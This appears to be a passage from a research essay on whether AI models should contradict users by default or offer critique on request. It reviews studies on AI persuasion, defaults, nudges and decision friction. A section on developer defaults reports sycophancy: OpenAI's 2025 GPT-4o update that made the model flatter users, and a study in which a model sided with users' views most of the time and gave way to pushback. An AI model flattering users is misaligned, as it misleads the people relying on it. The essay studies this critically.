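*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) was an early study that made AI disagreement look powerful. People described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against it over three rounds. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. This was surprising because belief in conspiracy theories was supposed to be nearly immune to evidence.

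Later studies have found more cases of AI persuading people. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which AI shifted voters' preferences between candidates in real elections and out-argued human debaters. But experiments on everyday disagreement have had weaker and less consistent results.

In a study of 482 adults, Atamer and colleagues (2026) found that agreement from an AI raised people's confidence. Disagreement didn't significantly lower it, but left people less willing to use the AI again. Confidence followed the same pattern in Röthlingshöfer's diagnosis experiment. If this is typical, a chatbot that disagrees half the time will still make people more confident overall.

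Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, had more encouraging results from two experiments with 1,035 Americans. Participants rated their views on aid to Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy, then wrote at least three sentences on the issue they felt most strongly about. GPT-4o-mini argued against them until they had sent at least six messages. One version was firm and direct. Another acknowledged their points, hedged its own and asked them questions, which Hruschka and Appel call receptiveness and active listening. A control group chatted about firefighters.

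People given counterarguments ended up with slightly less extreme views than the control group, and the effect was about the same whether the arguments were phrased receptively (d = 0.27) or bluntly (d = 0.28). In the first experiment alone, the differences between groups weren't significant. Across all participants, extremity fell by an average of more than half a point on a scale from zero to five, which is too much for the arguments alone to explain. The control group must have become less extreme too, probably because people tend to give milder answers the second time they're asked, which also made Eder's results hard to interpret.

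The AI's manner strongly affected other outcomes. Compared with the blunt version, the receptive version made people feel warmer towards those who disagreed with them (d = 0.55 on a cold-to-warm scale) and far more willing to talk to the same AI again (d = 1.35). People also wrote to it more politely, but they were no more polite when replying to another person's opinion on a different topic.

In both this study and Rathje's, facts or arguments changed people's views, while validation or courtesy made the chat pleasant. The difference is that the facts in Rathje's study hardened views and the arguments here softened them. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that the balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. A company can therefore probably make objections kinder without making them weaker. The man is no less likely to take in the point about six months' rent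 if the chatbot first says that his job sounds awful, and he is more likely to come back.

### Why disagreement works in some experiments

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each discuss a political issue of their choice with GPT-4.1 in September 2025. The chatbot presented itself as a supporter of the participant's own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. People's own positions didn't shift detectably, whichever chatbot they had. But those whose chatbot claimed to support the other party and agreed with them felt warmer towards that party and thought its position on the issue was closer to their own.

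The table compares this with the experiments in which disagreement had more effect.

| Experiment | Topic | Exchange | Form of disagreement | Compared with | Effect on people's own position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Röthlingshöfer and colleagues | A stranger's diagnosis | One spoken reply | A different verdict | An AI that agreed | 45.7% changed their answer, against 1.2% |
| Batista and Griffiths | A number rule | Two examples | Counterexamples | Confirming examples | Confidence fell instead of rising |
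| Hruschka and Appel | The person's most extreme political view | Six or more messages | Counterarguments | A chat about firefighters | Slightly less extreme |
| Kim and colleagues | A political issue the person chose | Up to four exchanges | The view of a Democrat or Republican | An AI from their own party that agreed | No detectable change |

The topic explains much of the difference. Almost half the people guessing about a stranger's symptoms changed their answer after a single reply, whereas people who had picked a political issue that mattered to them didn't change their views after several. The man's decision is probably more like the political issues.

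The findings conflict less once we separate what people believe from how confident they are. In the diagnosis experiment, disagreement changed many answers but left average confidence about the same. Atamer's result on confidence and Hruschka and Appel's result on extremity could therefore both be right.

The quality of the objection matters too. A counterexample disproves a number rule. Costello's chatbot answered the particular evidence each believer had offered. Kim's chatbot mainly represented a party supporter with a certain opinion, and learning that a Republican disagrees with you is little evidence about tariffs. This fits Rathje's finding that facts account for most of the persuasion. It also suggests why conspiracy theories might be easier to shift than political views, since a claim about what happened on a certain day can be factually false, unlike a preference for lower taxes.

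Hruschka and Appel's conversations were longer than Kim's, but length does not explain persuasion well. The shortest exchange in the table changed the most minds, and time spent chatting made no difference in Conlon and Schwardmann's data. Tone explains persuasion even less well, because Hruschka and Appel varied it directly and people's positions moved just as far regardless of tone.

Kim's result is more striking because the study compared disagreement with agreement, rather than with a chat about firefighters. If agreement makes people more extreme and disagreement makes them less so, that comparison should produce a bigger difference, yet Kim and colleagues detected no difference. The way they measured positions may be partly responsible. People rated their agreement with a summary of their own opinion, which they had checked and could edit, and it's awkward to disagree with such a summary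 ten minutes later.

### Whether a challenge makes people readier for another

Even if one objection changes little, it could matter a lot if it made people more willing to ask for the next one. Lira Luttges and colleagues tested something close to this. They had 1,069 Democrats and Republicans talk with a chatbot for five minutes. Some discussed immigration with a chatbot that represented a typical member of the other party, and the others discussed whether cats or dogs are better. Everyone then chose between a three-minute conversation with a real member of the other party and three minutes reflecting on their own death, and had to do what they chose.

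The conversation was chosen by 67% of people after they talked to the chatbot from the other side, compared with 61% after the cats and dogs, a difference of about one person in 17. The effect was clear among Republicans but not among Democrats, though it didn't differ significantly between the parties. People had been told to find out what the other side thought, which is gentler than having a chatbot attack their own opinions.

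The change probably happened because people discovered the other side was less extreme than they had imagined. In another of the experiments, 500 people estimated their opponents' views on green products more accurately after ten minutes with the chatbot. The chatbots expressed more extreme views than the real partisans they represented, but they still helped because many participants, particularly Democrats, had started with even less accurate estimates. By the same logic, a flawed critique of the man's plan can still improve his judgement if it is less wrong than he is.

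Hruschka and Appel also asked people how willing they were to talk to someone who disagreed with them. Those who had argued with the receptive chatbot were more willing than those who had argued with the blunt one (d = 0.29). But the researchers didn't compare either group's willingness with the firefighter group's, so the receptive chatbot may have encouraged people, or the blunt one may have put them off.

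Kim and colleagues found a change in the other direction. People were most satisfied, and most willing to have more such discussions, after talking to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them. By comparison, willingness was 0.82 points lower on a five-point scale after a chatbot from the other party disagreed with them. Most of that drop came from the party label, because willingness was already 0.63 points lower when a chatbot from the other party agreed. Disagreement lowered willingness by only about 0.2 points, whichever party the chatbot was from. It lowered satisfaction more, by 0.80 points when the chatbot was from their own party.

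The effect of a challenge depended on what it was compared with. People were slightly more willing to hear further disagreement after a challenge than after small talk about pets, and a courteous challenge made them more willing than a rude one. But they were less willing after a challenge than after pleasant agreement. Agreement is the relevant comparison for an assistant that already flatters its users, so adding objections will probably lose it some goodwill at first. Being courteous and leaving out party labels can reduce that loss.

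None of these researchers offered people a critique button afterwards, so we don't know whether people who tolerate a challenge would ask for one. The closest evidence, from Ibrahim's three-week study, is discouraging, because people with the challenging chatbot kept asking for verdicts about as often as people with the sycophantic one.

Any new openness may also be brief. Lira Luttges and colleagues contacted 924 Democrats a week after each had chatted for five minutes with a chatbot that either represented Republicans or discussed pets. The first group's extra warmth towards Republicans had fallen from almost ten points out of 100 straight after the chat to about one point, too small to distinguish from zero in the main analysis. Nearly all of Kim's effects had gone after a month. Costello's lasted longer, but those people had learned that a particular claim was false, which they could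 remember without staying in any special mood. Similarly, the man may forget that he once enjoyed being contradicted but still remember how many months his savings would last.

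## What defaults and friction achieve and what they cost

The man who wants to quit his job has to see how long his savings would last before he can remember it. If he never asks, the company behind his assistant could show him the figure by default. It could also add friction, such as by asking him to name the main risk of quitting before he gets his ten reasons. Researchers have tested both methods many times, but mostly on choices that don't involve being contradicted, such as joining a pension scheme.

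### Why people keep defaults

People keep a preselected option for at least three reasons. Changing it takes effort, the preselection can look like a recommendation, and the option can become their reference point, so giving it up feels like a loss. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) examined these reasons in a meta-analysis of 58 sets of results from 73,675 people. Every experiment compared an opt-out choice, where people got the option unless they refused it, with an opt-in choice, where they got it only if they asked.

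The opt-out version raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points when the choice was yes or no. Results varied widely. Of the 58 studies, 46 showed a significant increase, ten showed no significant effect and two showed a significant decrease.

Two coders rated how strongly each default was likely to involve each of the three reasons. Defaults that looked like a recommendation or like the status quo had larger effects. Effort made no significant difference, but the experiments seldom varied it. Governments do vary it; Chile, for example, at first let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, which covers many methods besides defaults, found that changes to effort had the largest effect of the six types it compared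 (d = 0.52).

The three reasons defaults work may apply only weakly to an assistant that objects by default. Users could switch the objections off with one click or one typed sentence. Those who distrust the company may see the setting as interference, and Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults worked less well when people distrusted whoever set them. Someone who has used an agreeable assistant for two years is also used to agreement, so the objections would feel like a change. New users may accept a critical default more readily than existing ones.

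A German pension reform that enrolled low-paid employees by default raised their participation by 23 percentage points, even though most of them actively opted out (Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter, abstract in New Economics Papers, 2026). The effect was stronger among people who didn't know whether they were in the scheme, and the researchers describe defaults as weaker when opting out is easy. An assistant that challenges users by default may therefore have less effect, because users would notice its repeated objections and could easily leave.

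Defaults may also weaken when people have more time to decide. In the experiments in *The Limits of Defaults*, defaults had a clear advantage when people had to decide quickly, but a trivial one or none when they took longer. An assistant's users encounter its settings every day, so they have plenty of time to change them.

### The dispute over nudges

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined 447 results from 212 publications on nudges and reported an average effect of d = 0.43. But journals may publish too large a share of studies in which nudges worked. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) tried to correct for this in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, and their estimate of the average fell to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include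 defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. They described the evidence on these nudges as undecided.

A second critique, by Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, used another method and also found an average effect of about zero. Maier and colleagues noted that effects varied so much that some nudges might work despite the near-zero average. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objected that an average of such different studies is meaningless, with or without the correction. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues agreed that the variation was an important issue.

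Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) explains that the corrected average depends on an assumption behind both corrections, that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. About 91% of the published effects are positive, most of them small and a few very large. When the positive half of the curve appears without the negative half, the models treat the gap as evidence that researchers left many harmful nudges unpublished. The data would fit equally well if nudges seldom backfire and only a few work very well. Using the positive results alone, Replication Index estimates an average of 0.37, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60.

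One of the very large effects in this average came from a cafeteria where customers ate more on days when the portions were bigger (d = 3.08). Many customers finished the dish and so had the same score, and this lack of variation inflated the result. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80.

More data haven't settled how well nudges work. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a review of 14 meta-analyses in which the average effect became indistinguishable from zero after correction, and no feature of a nudge reliably identified the ones that work. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reached a similar conclusion about climate nudges.

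The figure of 0.68 for defaults is therefore probably too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for publication bias and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing, but they advised caution because the studies varied so much. Defaults still have better support than most nudges, and the jump in the use of ChatGPT's reasoning models after software began choosing the model is hard to explain without a default effect. A company could reasonably expect a default to put objections in front of many more users than a button would, but it couldn't calculate how many more from a meta-analysis of pensions, organ donation and shopping.

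### From the screen to the mind

An employee enrolled in a pension by default saves for retirement even if they throw away the letter, but a critique shown by default does nothing for a user who ignores it. The 27-point gain is therefore at best an estimate of how many more people would be shown the critique. The man could still scroll past the paragraph on savings to reach the draft he asked for.

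Hospitals have long shown doctors advice they didn't request. Kawamoto and colleagues found that automatic advice succeeded far more often than advice doctors had to look up, but doctors also dismiss much of it. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. An override can be the right decision, for example when a doctor already knows about the risk and is monitoring the patient. But if most alerts are unimportant, a busy doctor may well dismiss an important one without reading it.

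*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker et al., 2017) found that clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same patient visit. Acceptance also fell as the share of repeated reminders rose. However, newly introduced reminders didn't lose their effect over the following months. Clinicians seem to have tired of the number and repetition of reminders more than of reminders themselves.

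If critiques in a conversation followed the same pattern, the fourth would be only about a third as likely to be accepted as the first ($0.7^3 \approx 0.34$). An assistant that brings up savings once, when the man first mentions resigning, may therefore do more good than one that brings them up in every reply. Nudges in other fields also fade. Mehic (2026), in *How Effective is Nudging in the Long Run?*, found that environmental nudges had significant effects for up to 60 days, but the effects clearly weakened over time.

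### Making people think first

Friction is meant to solve the attention problem. In an early experiment on AI advice, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI offered suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

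Some people saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs that the researchers call cognitive forcing functions. They had to decide for themselves before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. Another group had no AI.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people with the forcing designs. The forcing designs also helped people find the right ingredient 27% of the time, up from 8%. People with no AI found it 49% of the time, so the designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

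Over all the questions, the two ways of presenting the AI did equally well, with 56% right for immediate suggestions and 57% for forcing. Since the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, those averages imply roughly how people did when it was right:

$$\frac{0.56 - 0.25 \times 0.08}{0.75} \approx 72\%, \qquad \frac{0.57 - 0.25 \times 0.27}{0.75} \approx 67\%$$

Friction seems to have made people reject some good advice along with the bad. Objections to people's plans could similarly prevent some mistakes but also lead some people to abandon sound decisions. Whether the objections do more good than harm depends on how often the plans are bad.

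Friction reduced goodwill less than later summaries suggest. On five-point scales, people who used the forcing designs were slightly less keen to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78) and trusted it slightly less (3.72 against 3.91), but neither difference was statistically significant. They did find the system more complex. Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off between liking and performance because people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. This is a correlation, and part of it may be that people who trust the system follow its bad advice.

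When the AI was wrong, friction raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy hard thinking. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could have been chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient. Friction may therefore help people who would never press a critique button, though it may help them less.

The click-to-see design reduced over-reliance about as much as the other two. Unlike a critique button, which makes the objections optional, it made the AI's advice optional. A company could do the same with the Probe example by showing the man the considerations on both sides first and having him click to see the ten reasons to quit.

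Later experiments used modern chatbots and longer tasks, with mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before judging the draft, some people had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some to do both.

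The paper's headline result is that people who looked for assumptions accepted faulty drafts least often. But the difference was significant only in comparison with people who got "what if" questions, not with people who got no questions. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of accurate feedback than the group with no questions. The two analyses point in opposite directions, so the experiment is weak support for this kind of friction. Users also thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, even though the people who got them accepted faulty drafts significantly more often than the assumptions group.

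The clearest gain comes from friction that involved no disagreement. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), 297 workers wrote two professional briefs with an AI. Before the AI drafted the first brief, half of them had to specify their goals and break the task into parts. Their first briefs were modestly better (0.29 standard deviations), and so were their second briefs, which they wrote without the planning step (0.21).

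The planning group took 28 minutes over the first brief, compared with 16 for the other group. They found it more taxing, rated the AI as less helpful and felt less in control. On the second brief, the two groups took the same time. Spending twelve extra minutes once may be worthwhile if it forms a lasting habit, but the second brief came straight after the first, so the habit may have been short-lived. A user deciding whether to keep the feature would also notice the extra time and effort before the benefit.

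In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested six kinds of friction with 24 people writing short paragraphs. One chatbot gave no answers and instead asked questions that challenged the user's premises. Another required prompts of at least 20 words, and a third revealed its answer only while the user held down four keys. All six increased people's workload and their sense that the writing was their own. With each of the six, writing a paragraph took longer on average than writing one without AI.

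The chatbot that only asked questions is closest to a critic. People recalled about twice as much of what they had written with it as with an ordinary chatbot. One participant found its questions helpful for critical thinking. Another, who already knew what to argue and wanted "information or things to back up my thoughts", found them frustrating. The man preparing his speech to his wife would probably find them frustrating too.

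Some participants also got around the obstacles. One met the 20-word minimum by typing repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier answers. Similarly, a man who has to name the main risk of quitting before he gets his draft can type "money" and carry on.

### Weeks of opposing news

A few researchers have exposed people to opposing views for weeks, rather than showing them a single objection. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) offered randomly chosen American Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. The offer changed which news sites people visited. Those with outlets from the other side felt less negative about the opposing party afterward, but Levy found no evidence that the outlets' leanings changed political opinions.

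Facebook's algorithm also showed people fewer posts from outlets they disagreed with, even after they had subscribed to them. An assistant that learns from its user's reactions could similarly come to raise fewer objections, even with its critique setting still on.

In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), Bail and colleagues paid Twitter users to spend a month following an automated account that retweeted politicians, commentators and organisations from the opposing political side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became substantially more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative account became slightly more liberal, though that change could have been due to chance.

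Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, found the opposite reaction. In September 2020 they paid regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN for up to seven hours a week. After a month, the viewers had learned things Fox had covered little, especially about Covid, and some of their political attitudes had become more moderate. When the payments ended, most went back to their old habits and the effects largely faded.

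The three experiments differ in what people saw. Republicans who read tweets from the other side's politicians mostly learn what liberals think of them, while those who watch hours of television news hear many facts that are new to them. This fits the chatbot experiments, in which facts and arguments changed people's views more reliably than expressions of disagreement did. So a default critique based on job-search times should be safer than one that calls the man's plan rash.

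These results also suggest that a critical default would have to stay on to keep working, at least for broad attitudes. The man needs the default for only one decision, so a month might be enough.

### The defaults that developers choose

Every assistant has a default attitude to its user's opinions, and a developer can change it with a single update. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, that made it noticeably more flattering, and began to withdraw it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Tests with small groups of users had looked good, and OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly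 off. Its release process had no specific test for sycophancy.

OpenAI unintentionally made its assistant more flattering for hundreds of millions of people, none of whom chose the change. A critique button would have helped little, because it would have relied on the same model. But OpenAI could also reverse the change for everyone at once, which no campaign to teach better prompting could have done.

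Ordinary models still tend to favour the user's view. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions and found that it sided with the user's stated view on 72% to 80% of questions across three question sets, where 50% would be neutral. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the model's final answer was right 60% of the time, compared with 82% when it was instructed to put accuracy before agreement.

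They then tested how much people liked the more accurate setting. In one study, 200 Americans each discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one version of the model. People rated the accuracy-first version lower than the ordinary one on respect (by 0.78 points out of five), satisfaction (0.64) and trust (0.52), although it was instructed to be respectful. Its ratings were still favourable, averaging about 3.7, and people talked to it for just as long.

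The accuracy-first version changed opinions no more often than the ordinary one. Participants lost confidence in 13.9% of their discussions with it, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary version, although the test across all versions fell just short of significance after correction. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people minded the disagreement or the way the model expressed it. Hruschka and Appel found that courtesy made people far more willing to return to an AI that argued with them, which suggests that a more courteous version could recover some of the lost goodwill.

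Two other versions, told to flatter, scored no higher than the ordinary model. A company may therefore gain little by making its assistant more sycophantic than today's, but could lose some approval by making it less so, which gives each company a reason to wait for the others to reduce sycophancy first.

OpenAI's written policy allows either choice. Its Model Spec, which publicly describes how it wants its models to behave, changed on 29 October 2026 to follow five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. The man asked for help with a speech, so under this policy he should presumably get it, but honesty and care could also justify a sentence about his savings. The new version relies more on the model's judgement where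 instructions don't cover a case, so how often users see an objection will depend on training they can't inspect.

### Paternalism, false balance and the company's own views

Some people object that lecturing a user about his savings by default treats him like a child. One reply is that the company can tell him about the setting without weakening its effect. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether the nudge is disclosed. If that holds for critique, an openly labelled default would mostly help people who welcome objections, and those who don't could turn it off.

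This is a better answer to the charge of manipulation than to the charge of disrespect, because a default still assumes the man needs it, even if he can switch it off. Friction is harder to defend because he can't skip it. The case for it is strongest when a mistake would hurt someone else, and fairly weak for a decision about one's own career.

False balance is a harder problem. An assistant that must always present another side will raise objections even to vaccines, and readers may take the presence of an objection as a sign that experts disagree. Giving each objection the weight the evidence supports, which is sometimes none, requires the assistant to identify when the user is right. It can usually do this on settled facts, but when a man asks whether he should leave his job, it has only what he has typed to go on.

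Another worry is that the company decides which beliefs to challenge. If an assistant questioned plans to join a union more often than plans to accept overtime, no single user would notice, but the effect across millions could be large. A default challenge reaches everyone and looks like ordinary help. A button for requesting a critique limits the exposure to people who asked and who know they are reading one side, but it doesn't remove the problem, because the same model writes the critique.

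Companies could publish their rules for when the assistant objects, and outsiders could send it pairs of prompts that take opposite positions to see whether it challenges both equally. These tests would catch crude political bias. They would be less likely to catch commercial bias, such as an assistant that questions users' other plans but not a plan to upgrade their subscription, unless testers looked for it.

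### Between a button and a default

A company could avoid choosing for users by making them choose once, when they first open the assistant. They might compare an agreeable answer and a challenging answer to the same question, then pick the style they want. Every user would then see the option and agree to the style they get. In Ibrahim's experiment, which worked much like this, between a fifth and a quarter of people picked the challenging chatbot.

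The drawback is timing, because new users want to get started and may click whatever closes the window. They also don't yet know which decisions they will bring to the AI. Asking again after a month would help, since they would then have their own conversations to judge from, but each repeat makes the question more like an alert.

Another option is to challenge people only when the stakes are high. This would avoid most of the irritation and keep objections rare enough for people to notice them. But the software would have to recognise major decisions, and rare events are hard to detect without many false alarms. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 conversations involve a major decision. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would produce 90 useful challenges and 495 pointless ones, so about 85% of its challenges would be pointless. If it wrongly flagged only 0.5%,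 there would be about 50 pointless challenges, and nearly two thirds of the total would be useful.

The least intrusive design puts an opposing point inside the ordinary answer. The man gets his speech, followed by a note that his wife will probably ask how long the savings would last. The note takes a few seconds to read and helps with what he asked for. When Leung and Urminsky had a chatbot give balanced answers about ageing, people rated those answers about as useful as ordinary ones. Naveed and Fain's participants responded less favourably, perhaps because they were defending opinions they had just stated, while most of Leung and Urminsky's only wanted information.

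However, users can easily skip over a sentence inside an answer, and it might also replace a fuller critique. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier research which found that adding explanations and sources to a chatbot's answers can make people less willing to ask follow-up questions. Users who see one objection may likewise assume that the assistant has checked for others. Ending the sentence with an offer to go through the remaining risks would make clear that the assistant hasn't checked for them, and would put a critique button where it is most relevant.

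### A break-even calculation

Whether a default beats a button depends on how many people would press the button. The following numbers are invented, because nobody has measured them together. Suppose that critique on request gives one unit of benefit to each user who uses it. A default critique gives half a unit to the 60% of users who keep it, since many of them will only skim it. It gives nothing to the 30% who switch it off, and it costs half a unit for each of the 10% who leave for a more sycophantic rival. The default's average benefit per user is

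$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0 + 0.1 \times (-0.5) = 0.25$$

The optional feature matches this if 25% of users use it. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the assumptions | Default's average benefit | Uptake the button needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 25% |
| People who keep the default gain 0.25 | 0.10 | 10% |
| People who keep the default gain 0.75 | 0.40 | 40% |
| 40% keep it and 50% switch it off | 0.15 | 15% |
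| 80% keep it and 10% switch it off | 0.35 | 35% |
| 30% leave and 10% switch it off | 0.15 | 15% |
| Nobody leaves and 40% switch it off | 0.30 | 30% |
| Each person who leaves loses 2 units | 0.10 | 10% |
| Each person who presses the button gains 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Each person who presses the button gains 2 | 0.25 | 12.5% |

The benefit to people who keep the default matters a lot and is also the figure most likely to shrink. If repetition reduced it to 0.1, the average benefit of the default would be only 0.01 per user, and a button that 1% of people used would match it. Several results that were each modestly worse than expected could together make the default harmful. If people who kept the default gained 0.25, but only 40% kept it and 30% left, the average would be -0.05, and the company would do better to offer nothing.

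The value of a requested critique is just as uncertain. It may be worth more than one unit, because people who press the button ask at a time that suits them and will probably read the result. But if most of them already question their own plans, they may gain only half a unit, and half of all users would then have to press the button.

The same calculation can be applied to a forced choice at the start. If 22% of people picked a challenging assistant and gained half a unit each, and nobody left, the average gain across everyone would be 0.11 units. That is less than half the default's gain under the original assumptions, but slightly more than its gain of 0.10 in the table's two worst cases.

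Whether the break-even figure of 25% is attainable also depends on what counts as using the button. Earlier evidence makes it look attainable if one press a year is enough, since about two thirds of clinicians used their optional systems at least once. As a share of conversations, 25% looks far out of reach, given that only 1.6% of prompts in Xue and colleagues' study asked for a source. But most conversations don't need a critique, so the relevant figure is how many people press the button when they are about to make a decision like resigning. No company has published that figure.
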